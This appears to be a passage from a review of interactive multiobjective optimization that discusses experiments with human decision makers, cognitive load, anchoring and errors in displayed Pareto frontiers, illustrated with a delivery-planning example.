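Researchers have seldom tried these methods on groups of people. Aksoy, Butler and Minor (1996), in *Comparative studies in interactive multiple objective mathematical programming*, noted that most of the procedures proposed in the previous two decades had gone without tests in real decisions or comparisons with each other. The 2021 survey shows how little had changed:

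| Who supplied the preferences | Experiments |
|---|---|
| A value function | 15 |
| An artificial decision maker | 3 |
| One person, often an author of the paper | 18 |
| Several people | 12 |

Afsar and colleagues set out to cover the previous 20 years, then added older papers because so few of the newer ones involved real decision makers. Only one of the 12 experiments with several people, from 2003, falls within those 20 years. Most participants were students or university staff. The largest group, in a 1985 experiment on buying a car, had 111 students and 31 professionals.

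Three of the experiments gave participants problems with three objectives each. In *Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion Optimization* (Wallenius, 1975), students and managers planned production, inventory and labour for a fictitious company. *A comparative evaluation of interactive solution methods for multiple objective decision models* (Buchanan and Daellenbach, 1987) used a production scheduling problem. Buchanan (1994) gave each participant two problems, one about planning production and one about a river basin.

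| Experiment | Participants | Methods | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallenius | 18 students and 18 managers | Geoffrion–Dyer–Feinberg, STEM, trial and error | Confidence, ease of use and understanding, usefulness of the information, speed of convergence, favourite and least favourite method, computing time |
| Buchanan and Daellenbach | 24 students and staff | Zionts–Wallenius, surrogate worth trade-off, Chebyshev, GUESS | Confidence, ease of use and understanding, favourite and least favourite method, computing time, total time |
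| Buchanan | 24 management students | PLANE, CONE, GUESS | Confidence, ease of use and understanding, how well the method captured preferences, number of rounds, total time |

Buchanan found that preferences among the three methods varied significantly. He also argued that a method should give people both a solution and a chance to learn about their own preferences. According to the survey, the first two experiments accounted for the order in which participants used the methods, but Buchanan's did not. In his experiment, what participants learned from one method may therefore have helped them with the next.

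Nearly all of these measures are ratings or times. None shows how far participants ended up from their best outcome, because nobody knew what that was. Afsar and colleagues count 18 experiments that measured whether a method reached the most preferred solution, and also 18 that used value functions or artificial decision makers. Researchers seem to have checked accuracy when they had written the preferences themselves, and otherwise asked people how they felt.

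### GUESS and the effect of the starting point

GUESS, or a variant of it, appears in six of the 12 experiments with several people. It is about as simple as an interactive method can be. The user looks at the ideal and nadir points and guesses a target r somewhere between them. The solver then finds the attainable outcome z with the largest value of

minᵢ (nᵢ − zᵢ) / (nᵢ − rᵢ)

where n is the nadir point. Each fraction is the share of the desired improvement over the nadir that the outcome achieves, and the solver makes the smallest share as large as it can. The user looks at the result, adds limits on some objectives if they wish, and guesses again until satisfied.

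The frontier's nadir is (100,000, 49), so a target of (8,000, 33) means improving on it by 92,000 euros and 16 minutes. The plan (14,000, 35) achieves 93 percent of the first improvement and 87.5 percent of the second. Its two neighbours each achieve less than 82 percent on their weaker objective, so the solver returns (14,000, 35). The user states no weights, and measuring cost in cents wouldn't change the result. But like the reference point method, GUESS doesn't help the user choose the next target.

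Even so, GUESS did better than the far more sophisticated Zionts–Wallenius method in one important respect, the influence of the starting point on people's final solutions. Buchanan and Corner (1997), in *The effects of anchoring in interactive MCDM solution methods*, tested this influence with 84 students in four groups, who worked on a production scheduling problem with three objectives. The starting point influenced the final solutions with Zionts–Wallenius, but its effect was not statistically significant with free search, which is what GUESS offers. Buchanan and Corner suggest that a method's structure affects how strongly its users cling to the starting point.

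This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing accuracy without knowing what people want. If similar people start in different places and end in different places, some of them have probably missed their best outcome, unless the starting point changed what they wanted. The Zionts–Wallenius method has a convergence proof but did worse here than a method built on guesswork. A non-significant effect may still be real but too small to detect with 84 students. People could also be unaffected by the starting point and miss their best outcome for another reason.

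### Satisfied, or at their best outcome?

The experiments show that people can use these methods and will usually stop at an outcome they accept, but not that this outcome was the best one available to them. The evidence of satisfaction is weaker than it looks, because participants in the group experiments stopped when they were satisfied, so they had little reason to report anything else afterwards. Differences in their ratings can help compare methods, but a high rating is weak evidence that a method works. Only six of the 48 experiments measured satisfaction with the final solution or confidence in it.

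Ratings can also mix up people's opinions of the solution with their opinions of the process. In *An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties*, Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024) point out that someone may like the final solution but have found the process too demanding to repeat. They also report that most earlier papers leave out details such as the exact questions, so nobody can replicate those experiments with other methods. Their own questionnaire has separate questions about the process and the solution, and they tried it out in an experiment comparing three interactive methods.

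It also matters whether participants cared about the result. Wallenius's study used a fictitious company, so participants didn't have to live with the outcome. Afsar and colleagues recommend giving students problems in which they are responsible for the final solution, and acknowledge that recruiting enough experts is nearly impossible. In a 2019 comparison, an expert on wastewater treatment reported learning more about the problem from a navigation method than from NIMBUS. This opinion is informed, but it comes from one person working on one problem.

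Researchers could run a better test by paying participants according to a value function that the participants know and the software doesn't. This would show whether real people, who get impatient and make mistakes, can steer to a known optimum, but not whether a method helps them discover what they want. To test that, researchers could let people finish a search and then, preferably on another day, show them a wide selection of other outcomes to see whether they would switch. With the delivery plans, this check would take a minute or two because the whole frontier fits in a ten-row table.

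## Mental effort, learning and bias in experiments with people

Two people with the same preferences can settle on different plans because one of them got tired, misunderstood a question or saw a different plan first. Much of what researchers know about how much effort interactive methods take comes from a 2024 experiment with 164 students, more people than in any of the group experiments in the 2021 survey. The evidence on how the first plan people see affects their choice comes mostly from other studies.

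### Three kinds of load

Cognitive load is the amount of working memory that a task requires and a person uses. Psychologists distinguish three kinds. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the subject and depends partly on the person's abilities. Extraneous load comes from the way information is presented. Germane load is the effort of building up an understanding. For a user of the delivery assistant, weighing euros against minutes is intrinsic load, and searching for a plan in a badly sorted list is extraneous load. Working out that each minute saved costs more euros below 36 minutes is germane load.

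The best-known way to measure load is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration from low to high, and their own performance from good to poor. These ratings don't separate the three kinds of load, so a low score may mean that the screen was clear or that the person hardly thought about the tradeoffs.

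### Three methods, 164 students

Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues had tried out the approach of their 2024 experiment a year earlier. A small group solved the same problem with both the reference point method and NIMBUS, in different orders. The differences were not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. *Empirical studies for comparing interactive multiobjective optimization methods with human participants* (Misitano, Afsar and colleagues, 2024) describes this first study as a pilot.

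In 2024, the team gave each participant only one method, which let the researchers ask more questions without tiring people out. They assigned 64 students to E-NAUTILUS, 44 to NIMBUS and 56 to the reference point method. All studied economics or business at the University of Málaga, and their average age was 19. The problem had three objectives, which were to make a social, an economic and an environmental indicator as high as possible. The researchers based it on the United Nations' development goals so that it would matter to the students, as Misitano and colleagues explain. Two weeks before the experiment, the students learned about the problem and their method and took home documents to help them think about their preferences.

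The questionnaire had 29 items, some adapted from NASA-TLX. It left out physical demand and time pressure, which didn't apply. Here are the average answers to some of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The last column shows how likely differences at least this large would be if the methods were equally good.

| Statement, shortened | E-NAUTILUS | NIMBUS | Reference point method | p-value |
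|---|---|---|---|---|
| It took a lot of mental activity | 4.29 | 4.73 | 4.83 | 0.12 |
| I had to work hard | 3.84 | 4.27 | 4.60 | 0.013 |
| I felt frustrated | 3.51 | 4.22 | 3.92 | 0.12 |
| It took too many rounds | 3.21 | 4.37 | 4.23 | 0.0006 |
| I felt tired | 2.95 | 4.34 | 4.25 | 0.0001 |
| The method was easy to learn | 5.87 | 5.37 | 5.13 | 0.016 |
| The first results reflected my preferences | 4.97 | 5.34 | 4.05 | 0.0004 |
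| I could go back to earlier solutions | 5.35 | 5.02 | 4.11 | 0.0001 |
| I am satisfied with my performance | 5.21 | 5.49 | 4.79 | 0.028 |
| The solution I found is the best one | 4.33 | 5.05 | 4.28 | 0.038 |
| I am satisfied with the solution | 5.14 | 5.68 | 4.81 | 0.007 |

The researchers also recorded what participants did and asked them why they had stopped.

| | E-NAUTILUS | NIMBUS | Reference point method |
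|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 16 min 6 s | 14 min 4 s | 13 min 33 s |
| Started again from the beginning | 9.4% | 43.2% | 18% |
| Stopped before the fourth round | None | About 45% | About 36% |
| Stopped with a satisfactory solution | 50 of 64 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 56 |
| Stopped because the planned rounds were over | 8 of 64 | – | – |
| Stopped for other reasons, such as failing to find a good compromise | 6 of 64 | 4 of 44 | 16 of 56 |

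E-NAUTILUS users spent the most time but felt the least tired. They may have spent part of the extra time on the questionnaire, because additional questions appeared in the fourth round, and E-NAUTILUS was the only group in which everyone reached that round. They had also chosen the number of rounds at the start, which may have made the search feel shorter.

NIMBUS users were the most satisfied with their solution and the most convinced that it was the best. Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues think this is because NIMBUS makes it easier to fine-tune a result. NIMBUS users also reported the most frustration, but the difference was not statistically significant. The high restart rate suggests that many of them had trouble. The researchers suspect that some students didn't understand which classifications are valid. In NIMBUS, users must ask for at least one objective to improve and allow at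 least one to get worse.

The results on tiredness are stronger than those on satisfaction. The researchers compared the three groups on 30 ratings and found 13 significant differences at the usual 5 percent level, where chance alone would produce one or two. A strict correction for 30 comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.0017, and only four of the 13 differences meet it. All four are in the table: tiredness, the number of rounds, going back to earlier solutions, and how well the first results reflected people's preferences. NIMBUS's lead in satisfaction does not meet the threshold, although it may well be real.

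Nobody analysed which solutions the students chose. NIMBUS users may have been more confident because they had found better solutions, or because they had explored a small part of the frontier so thoroughly that it felt like the whole. Each method also had its own session, so differences between the sessions could have affected the ratings. Everything in the first table is self-reported by students, and the researchers don't expect students to be strongly involved in such a problem.

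Tulenvuo (2024), in *Developing a set of scales to assess interactive multiobjective optimisation methods*, reanalysed the answers of the same 164 students to see which questions belong together. The questions formed three groups, which Tulenvuo named cognitive load, satisfaction and decision-making support. The correlations between the groups were fairly weak, so Tulenvuo advises against combining their scores into one. This fits the experiment, where the least tiring method was not the one whose results people liked most. Tulenvuo also notes that the field had no validated questionnaire for interactive methods, and that the new scales still need testing on other data.

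### Why targets were hard to choose

Target values are probably often easier to interpret than abstract weights, as Ceyhan writes, but the reference point method did worst on most of the ratings above. Its users rated the ease of entering their preferences 5.13 out of 7, which was not significantly different from 5.25 for NIMBUS and 5.52 for E-NAUTILUS. Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues conclude that a target is simple to state, but that participants struggled to decide which target would lead to a satisfactory solution.

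The problem made this worse because its economic and environmental indicators were strongly opposed. Several students wrote that they had wanted high values on both, which was impossible, so the results they got back were quite different from what they had requested.

This can happen in the delivery example if the solver scales by the ranges of all 14 plans. A user who asks for 30 minutes at 5,000 euros gets the plan (25,000, 34) as the main result. The user keeps the 30-minute target but raises the budget to 20,000 euros, then to 60,000, and gets the same main result both times. Only a different target time or an enormous budget would change it. At least one student who used the reference point method stopped for this sort of reason, complaining that the program didn't work well and that the results wouldn't change.

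*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* repeats a broader criticism that most interactive methods are black boxes. People state preferences and receive a solution without knowing how their preferences led to it. In the delivery example, telling the user that "no plan under 100,000 euros gets below 34 minutes" would help them see which number to change.

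NIMBUS users can't ask to improve every objective at once, and one reported getting the same solution with different values. E-NAUTILUS users only had to pick the point they liked best.

### Exploring first, refining later

Researchers often divide an interactive search into two phases. In the learning phase, people find out what is attainable and whether their wishes are realistic, until they settle on a region of the frontier that interests them. In the decision phase, they compare outcomes within that region and choose one. A user of the delivery assistant might first learn that the four plans worth considering take 34 to 37 minutes, and then choose one of them.

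Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues propose using E-NAUTILUS in the first phase, because its users found it easiest to explore solutions with different conflicting values and got less tired. They would then use NIMBUS to refine the result, because its users felt it reacted best to their preferences.

The students' written answers support the idea that people have a lot to learn. Ninety-nine of the 164 said that at least one solution had surprised them, even after two weeks with the documents. They were often surprised by how much of one indicator they had to give up for another. If they had fixed weights or targets before the search, they would have based them on mistaken expectations about what was possible. All three groups also correctly identified the economic and environmental indicators as the pair that conflicted most, though some students may have known this from the documents.

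There was less evidence that preferences themselves changed. When asked what they hoped to achieve, participants gave much the same answers after the fourth round as after the first. Most wanted either to improve a favourite objective or to find a balance, and in later rounds they mainly fine-tuned these aims. Two weeks of preparation may already have settled their views, so a user who opens a chat with no preparation might change their mind more.

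The experiment can't show that the combination works, because no participant switched methods. When Misitano and colleagues presented the results in July 2024, they were still exploring how to compare methods when people switch between rounds. They also said they needed more experiments before drawing definitive conclusions about which method suits which situation.

Switching from E-NAUTILUS to NIMBUS could also cause problems, because users may be reluctant to move far from a starting point they helped to choose. If an early step in E-NAUTILUS had put the best plan out of reach, they would have to move away from that point to find it. A good experiment would start NIMBUS at the chosen point for some people and somewhere else for others, and check whether both groups ended up in the same place.

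### The pull of the first number

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information when making a judgment. Buchanan and Corner found anchoring with the Zionts–Wallenius method but no significant anchoring with free search. Sun and colleagues point out that only the Zionts–Wallenius method gives people a fixed solution to start from.

An anchor can also distort the value function that an analyst or an assistant derives from someone's answers. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) showed this in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, using answers from 320 people in six European countries who imagined renting an apartment. The rent ranged from 700 to 1,500 euros a month, and the commute from 5 to 20 kilometres.

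For each attribute, participants had to find the midvalue, the point that splits the range into two halves of equal worth to them. For rent, this is the amount x at which a drop from 1,500 euros to x is just as attractive as a drop from x to 700. Someone who cares equally about every euro would say 1,100. Before participants gave their own answer, most of them had to judge two suggested values:

| Group | Suggested rents (euros) | Average midvalue for rent | Average midvalue for commute |
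|---|---|---|---|
| Low anchor | 860, then 1,020 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| No anchor | None | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Low, then high | 860, then 1,340 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| High, then low | 1,340, then 860 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| High anchor | 1,340, then 1,180 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The midvalues are fractions of the range, because the researchers adjusted the ranges to each participant. On the full range, 0.42 corresponds to a rent of 1,036 euros and 0.49 to 1,092. The difference between the low and high groups was significant and roughly medium in size for both attributes. It also affected the score of a test apartment, which was lowest in the low group and highest in the high group.

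When people saw no suggestions, or one low and one high, their rent midvalues fell between those of the low and high groups. Sun and colleagues conclude that both remedies work. The evidence is stronger for rent than for the commute, where the differences among the five groups just missed significance and the paired suggestions gave results at or below the low group's. The high suggestions seem to have caused most of the bias, since people given no suggestions answered, on average, almost exactly like those given low ones.

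Sun and colleagues had to exclude 84 of the 404 people who completed the questionnaire, about one in five, because they gave midvalues outside the range or gave the same value three times. These people could not or did not answer properly even after working through an example. An assistant that asked users for midvalues in passing would probably get no better answers.

The 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, in which the choice of reference attribute changed people's weights, took its data from the same questionnaire. The two studies therefore show anchoring in two tasks, but mostly in the same people.

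In their review of earlier research, Sun and colleagues report that educating people about the bias or encouraging them to reflect often has a limited effect, while changing the structure of the task has worked more consistently. The delivery assistant could ask what a minute is worth without suggesting a figure, or open with two plans that are far apart, such as (6,000, 38) and (25,000, 34). Opening with two plans makes more work for the user. Sun and colleagues warn that repeated counter-anchors increase cognitive load, and that people may overcorrect if one of them is implausible.

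### Starting from a bad outcome

Miettinen and Ruiz base their argument for NAUTILUS partly on prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference level, and their aversion to losses can make them reluctant to give up the first plan they see.

Suppose a user of the delivery assistant values a minute at 7,000 euros but counts every loss double. At (9,000, 36), saving another minute costs 5,000 euros, which feels like 10,000, more than the minute is worth to them, so the user stays. If the same user had started at (14,000, 35), going back would save 5,000 euros, but the lost minute would feel like 14,000, so they would stay there too. Anyone who counts losses double and values a minute at between 2,500 and 10,000 euros will keep whichever of these two plans they see first.

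If the search starts at (25,000, 38) instead, both plans offer only gains. The first saves 16,000 euros and two minutes, worth 30,000 euros in total to this user. The second saves 11,000 euros and three minutes, worth 32,000 euros. The user correctly prefers the second plan, (14,000, 35), because there are no losses to overweight.

In 2006 experiments by Aloysius and colleagues, people who had to make explicit tradeoff judgments felt more conflicted about the decision. Miettinen and Ruiz, who cite these experiments, argue that such people may reject a decision tool or stop using it, however good its recommendations are.

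Loss aversion may also help explain why searches with the reference direction approach were fast but inconsistent. *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making* (Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius, 1990) reports such searches among management students and suggests prospect theory as a partial explanation. Loss aversion would make people's preferences depend on their current position in the search, as well as making them stop early.

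The evidence that a bad starting point solves the problem is still indirect. The 2024 experiment didn't vary the starting point within a method, so it couldn't test for anchoring. E-NAUTILUS users did feel less tired, but besides facing no losses, they also chose among points instead of entering numbers or classifying objectives. According to *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, saying which of two solutions you prefer is much easier than rating both numerically.

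Another remedy may be to let people jump wherever they like, which wouldn't take them through outcomes they would never accept. Free search works this way, and it avoided significant anchoring even though every move along the frontier involves a loss.

### Measuring load by more than questionnaires

People may not notice how a method strains them, or may report what they think researchers want to hear. *Effects of many conflicting objectives on decision-makers’ cognitive burden and decision consistency* (Kivikangas, Vilkkumaa and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines self-reports with measurements of bodily responses and behaviour. In the laboratory, participants chose repeatedly between options, none of which was better than another on every objective. As the number of objectives rose, their cognitive burden increased significantly, they began to consider only some of the objectives, and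 their choices became less consistent.

The shortcut is a particular problem for an assistant that learns from choices. Suppose each delivery plan also lists its number of late orders, and a user with too much to look at ignores that column. The assistant would infer that late orders don't matter to this user. Asking more similar questions would make the estimate more certain but no more accurate, because the user would keep ignoring the column. Showing two plans that differ only in cost and late orders would be a better check.

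A good display can reduce mental effort. *From Overload to Convergence* (2026) studied 32 people negotiating with an AI system over different numbers of issues. With the basic interface, NASA-TLX ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration rose steeply with the number of issues. A display that supported people's decisions lowered the load, especially when there were many issues. Negotiating and searching a frontier both require a person to keep track of several conflicting aims, although in a negotiation the other side also has interests.

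In an experiment described in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), people had a complex dialogue with a chatbot before making decisions, and both NASA-TLX and behavioural measures confirmed that the dialogue increased their mental load. The experiment also tested for status quo bias, the tendency to stick with the option presented as the current one. One such effect was slightly stronger under load, but load did not determine whether the bias appeared, and a task about investment portfolios showed no effect of either the status quo or the load. A simpler conversation would therefore spare users some effort, but they may still favour a plan marked as the current one.

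## What happens when the frontier shown is wrong

A user who is well rested, unbiased and clear about what they want can still end up with the wrong plan if the screen doesn't show what is attainable. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the user may be moving through the whole frontier, part of it, or some other set of points. The last two can hide good plans, and the third can also show plans that don't exist.

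A wrong frontier can also mislead an assistant about what the user wants. Users choose between plans by comparing the numbers they see, so a choice is good evidence of how they weigh those numbers. But the assistant would be wrong to assume that the user picked the best attainable plan, or to apply the user's tradeoffs to a different part of the frontier.

### Ranges that are too wide or too narrow

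Many methods scale each objective by its range on the frontier, so a wrong range can change the plan they return. An objective's best value is easy to find by optimizing that objective alone. Software often uses a payoff table to find the worst values, which together make up the nadir point. If the objectives are cost and time, for example, the software finds the cheapest plan and the fastest plan, then takes the higher of their two costs and the longer of their two times.

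In the delivery example, two plans tie for cheapest at 5,000 euros and two tie for fastest at 30 minutes. The solver may return either plan from each pair. Here is what equal weights then produce:

| Cheapest plan found | Fastest plan found | Implied price of a minute | Plan picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,000, 49) | (100,000, 30) | 5,000 euros | a tie: (9,000, 36) and (14,000, 35) |
| (5,000, 50) | (101,000, 30) | 4,800 euros | (9,000, 36) |
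| (5,000, 50) | (100,000, 30) | 4,750 euros | (9,000, 36) |
| (5,000, 49) | (101,000, 30) | 5,053 euros | (14,000, 35) |

The top row uses the true ranges, 95,000 euros and 19 minutes. In the other rows, the solver breaks the tie arbitrarily. The user sees one plan, described as balanced, and isn't told that another was just as good. If they accept it, an assistant might store the implied price as the user's own, although the user never named one.

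*Nadir Values* (Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl, 2000) shows that with two objectives, breaking ties properly gives the exact nadir. The solver finds the lowest cost, then the shortest time among plans at that cost, and repeats this with the objectives swapped. This returns the plans (5,000, 49) and (100,000, 30).

With three objectives, the cure no longer works, because the worst value of an objective may belong to an outcome that isn't the best on anything. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl give an example with eight Pareto optimal ways to connect the points of a small network, each with three costs:

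(11, 3, 6), (5, 6, 6), (7, 7, 2), (7, 3, 7), (4, 7, 7), (8, 5, 4), (6, 8, 3), (6, 5, 5)

The true nadir is (11, 8, 7). The lowest first cost is in (4, 7, 7), the lowest third cost is in (7, 7, 2), and two outcomes tie for the lowest second cost. The payoff table gives (11, 7, 7) or (7, 7, 7), depending on which of the two the solver returns. Both estimates are too low on the second cost because the 8 comes from (6, 8, 3), which doesn't have the lowest value on any cost. Taking the worst values among all possible networks, including wasteful ones, gives (11, 9, 8), which is too high.

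This matters most for the NAUTILUS methods, which start at the nadir and never let any cost rise. A user who starts at (11, 7, 7) cannot reach (6, 8, 3), because its second cost is 8 and the user started at 7. For a user who starts at (7, 7, 7), three of the eight outcomes are out of reach before the user has expressed any preference.

Isermann and Steuer (1987), in *Computational experience concerning payoff tables and minimum criterion values*, measured how often this happens. They generated random linear problems, ten of each size, and compared the payoff table with the true ranges. These results are for problems with ten constraints and ten variables:

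| Objectives | Ranges that were wrong | Share of a range missing, on average | Largest share missing in a problem, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 4% | 9% |
| 5 | 74% | 16% | 35% |
| 7 | 83% | 12% | 33% |

If 35 percent of an objective's range is missing, scaling by the shortened range makes each unit of the objective count about one and a half times as much as it should. Breaking ties doesn't reliably help. In one of the researchers' examples, 6 of the frontier's 25 corners lay outside the ranges from the ordinary payoff table, and 12 did after tie-breaking.

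These errors don't always matter. In the experiments in the table above, only 8 to 9 percent of the corners had a value outside the estimated ranges. *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization with a Focus on the Central Part* (2018) found that small errors in the ideal and nadir points barely move the estimated centre of the frontier. A user who wants a compromise on a smooth frontier may therefore lose very little. But a small error can still change the choice when the options are a short list of separate plans, as in the delivery example.

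An outcome outside the displayed range proves that the range is too narrow. A range that is too wide is harder to spot, but the software can check whether another plan beats the plan at the end of the range on one objective without being worse on any other.

Some methods estimate the nadir better than payoff tables do. For three objectives, Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl compute the frontier for each pair of objectives, discard any outcome that another one beats, and take the worst values among the rest. In their example, the solver finds (6, 8, 3) when it considers only the first and third costs. For linear problems, *A Heuristic for Estimating Nadir Criterion Values in Multiple Objective Linear Programming* reports that repeatedly moving in the direction that worsens one objective fastest gives much better estimates than payoff tables. A simpler option is to ask users for the worst values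 they would accept and scale by those. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) suggests using such limits in place of the nadir. The scale then reflects what the user said, but it changes whenever they revise a limit.

### Plans that exist only on the screen

In the Pareto Navigator example, a user who stopped halfway along the straight line between (6,000, 38) and (9,000, 36) saw a plan at 7,500 euros and 37 minutes that doesn't exist. The assistant might also wrongly infer that the user values each minute saved at 1,500 euros, the rate along the line. A user with that valuation would be equally happy at either end of the line and would consider the real plan (8,000, 37) 500 euros worse than either. Someone who deliberately stops in the middle more likely wants 37 minutes for a particular reason, such as a promise to restaurants. To find out, the assistant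 can show the three real plans and ask which one the user prefers.

A better display would show the range of possible costs. The two computed plans both minimize cost + 1,500 × time, with a total of 63,000. If the solver has found the minimum, no plan has a lower total, so a 37-minute plan must cost at least 63,000 − 55,500 = 7,500 euros. The 36-minute plan costs 9,000 euros, so the user can certainly get 37 minutes or better for that price. The screen could therefore show "between 7,500 and 9,000 euros", whereas the straight line shows only the optimistic end of this range.

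Hartikainen and colleagues describe similar bounds for the approximation in their nonconvex version of Pareto Navigator. Each approximate outcome a has an estimated error d. When lower values are better, some real outcome is at least as good as a + d on every objective, and no real outcome is at least as good as a − d on every objective. For the point (7,500, 37), an error of 500 euros and zero minutes would satisfy both bounds. They suggest using these bounds to decide when the approximation is good enough to show to a user, and showing the user the bounds as well.

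The artificial points that extend this approximation and bridge its gaps can be too optimistic. Hartikainen and colleagues illustrate this with three computed outcomes, (1, 3.25), (3, 3) and (4, 1), where less is better. When the parameter that controls the extension's steepness is 0.5, the extension from (1, 3.25) passes through (3, 2.25), which looks much better than the real outcome (3, 3). At 0.08, it passes just above (3, 3), so it is not too optimistic there. Hartikainen and colleagues show how to choose a safe value for the parameter from the tradeoff rates on the approximation.

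### A frontier with the wrong slope

The frontier shown to a user can be close to the true one near their choice and still mislead them about how much of one objective they must give up to gain more of another. Suppose a user wants more of two objectives, a and b, and values an outcome at a × b. The software shows the frontier 2a + b = 12, and the user picks the best outcome on it, (3, 6), which is worth 18. But the true frontier is a + b = 10, where the best outcome is (5, 5), worth 25.

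At (3, 6), the user would give up two units of b for one more unit of a. They stopped there because the frontier shown has the same tradeoff rate. The assistant can correctly infer weights of 2:1 for this user at this point, but it mistakenly assumes that they hold everywhere. On the true frontier, gaining a unit of a requires giving up only one unit of b, so an assistant that uses 2:1 keeps trading b for a until it reaches (10, 0), which has no value to the user.

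Projection does much better, because it starts from the outcome the user chose and doesn't use the inferred weights. The solver takes (3, 6) as a target and improves both objectives equally until it reaches the true frontier at (3.5, 6.5), an outcome worth 22.75.

The straight frontier makes the weights look worse than they often are. If the true frontier were the curve a² + b² = 50, the best outcome would still be (5, 5). The weights would lead to about (6.3, 3.2), worth 20, and projection would lead to about (3.3, 6.3), worth 20.5. On a curved frontier, a wrong rate moves the result only part of the way to an extreme.

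Projection fails when the user has chosen the wrong balance of a and b, because it keeps the difference between them. Suppose the software shows the frontier 9a + b = 18 and the user picks (1, 9), which is also on the true frontier. Projection leaves this point unchanged, and the values on the screen are correct. But the outcome is worth 9, and the user could have had one worth 25. So an accurate prediction for the chosen outcome doesn't show that the user saw the right tradeoffs.

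Projection also depends on how the solver scales the objectives. In the original example, the frontier shown has a range of 6 for a and 12 for b. If the solver scales by these wrong ranges, it raises b twice as fast as a and ends at about (3.3, 6.7), worth 22.2.

The remedy is to compute a few real outcomes near the user's choice. Next to (1, 9), the user would see (2, 8), worth 16, and learn that gaining a unit of a means giving up one unit of b instead of nine. They could keep moving until they reached (5, 5).

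Hartikainen and colleagues demonstrated projection in a session about running a wastewater treatment plant. Finding one Pareto optimal outcome took about half an hour, so the user explored an approximation built from 195 of them. The table compares the point he chose with the real outcome that projection found. The last column shows the change as a share of the range shown in the interface.

| Objective | On the screen | After projection | Change |
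|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen (grams per cubic metre) | 17.9 | 16.49 | 47% of the range better |
| Aerator power (kilowatt-hours) | 413.0 | 423.8 | 22% worse |
| Methanol (grams per cubic metre) | 11.3 | 8.6 | 5% better |
| Suspended solids (tons per day) | 14,800 | 14,662 | 9% better |
| Biogas (cubic metres per day) | 9,480 | 9,235 | 17% worse |

The user accepted the real outcome, and Hartikainen and colleagues report that it matched the one on the screen well. The match looks looser in the table, where nitrogen changed by almost half its range. Someone who cared mainly about power might have rejected the real outcome. This is one session with one user, so it shows that projection can work but not how often it does.

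If the user dislikes the projected outcome, Hartikainen and colleagues recommend computing more outcomes, rebuilding the approximation and navigating again. The rebuilt approximation contains every new outcome, so it becomes more accurate in the area that interested the user, though it could become less accurate elsewhere.

### Predictions that may be wrong

Sometimes the software has to predict the objective values. For example, a delivery time depends on traffic, and an engineering simulation may take too long to run for every design. The software then learns a model from earlier results and shows the model's predictions.

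Choosing the plan with the best prediction favours plans whose predictions are too optimistic. Suppose ten plans each cost 12,000 euros and actually take 36 minutes, and the predicted times have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one minute. On average, the shortest predicted time will be about 34.5 minutes. A user who could get a 36-minute plan for 9,000 euros may pay 3,000 euros more to save a minute and a half, even though the more expensive plan also takes 36 minutes.

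The assistant can still learn from this choice. The user was willing to pay 3,000 euros for what looked like 1.5 minutes, so a minute seems to be worth at least 2,000 euros to them. If the assistant later replaces the predicted time with the measured time, the record will make it look as if the user chose to pay 3,000 euros for nothing. To avoid this, the assistant should store both the values the user saw and the values they got.

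Prediction errors can also make the software discard good plans. In the delivery example, (25,000, 34.8) is off the frontier because (25,000, 34) is faster at the same cost. If both times were predictions with the errors above, and nothing else were known about the plans, the plan predicted to be slower would have about a 29 percent chance of actually being faster. If the software removes that plan too early, the user can't find out whether it is.

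Some models, including Gaussian processes, estimate their own uncertainty. If a model predicts a value ŷ with standard deviation s, the software can show the interval from ŷ − αs to ŷ + αs, where a larger α gives a wider, more cautious interval. The optimistic ends of these intervals show where a better plan might exist. The user can then ask for an exact calculation in that area, so the software doesn't spend hours on plans nobody wants.

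But intervals make choices harder to interpret. A user may reject a plan predicted to take between 32 and 36 minutes because 36 would be too slow. An assistant that looks only at the average of 34 would conclude that the user doesn't care much about speed. Asking about plans with exact values would separate the user's attitude to risk from their attitude to time.

Exact calculations can also correct the predictions. *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization with a Focus on the Central Part* warns that earlier observations bias predictive models' estimates of the ideal and nadir points, so the software may be wrong about regions it has hardly sampled. Over many sessions, the assistant can also check whether the plans users choose turn out worse than predicted more often than better. If they do, it should make its predictions less optimistic or calculate the leading plans exactly before the user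 decides.

### A solver that misses better plans

Even with exact values, a solver may return a plan that isn't on the frontier. Miettinen and colleagues point out that, unless the problem is convex or the solver can search globally, in practice it finds plans that are only locally Pareto optimal, which means that a very different plan might beat them even though no nearby plan does.

Ceyhan reports an example from real delivery data, with 449 orders and 284 couriers. The company's solver is a heuristic, which is fast but doesn't guarantee the best answer. The user wanted the lowest possible total delivery delay and got a plan that totaled 285 minutes of delivery delay, 668 minutes of travel to pickup points and 4 minutes of pickup delay. The user then asked ParetoChat to give delivery delay strict priority. The new plan was worse, with the same delivery delay and travel time but 10 minutes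 of pickup delay. ParetoChat checks whether a new plan repeats an earlier one, but not whether an earlier one is better.

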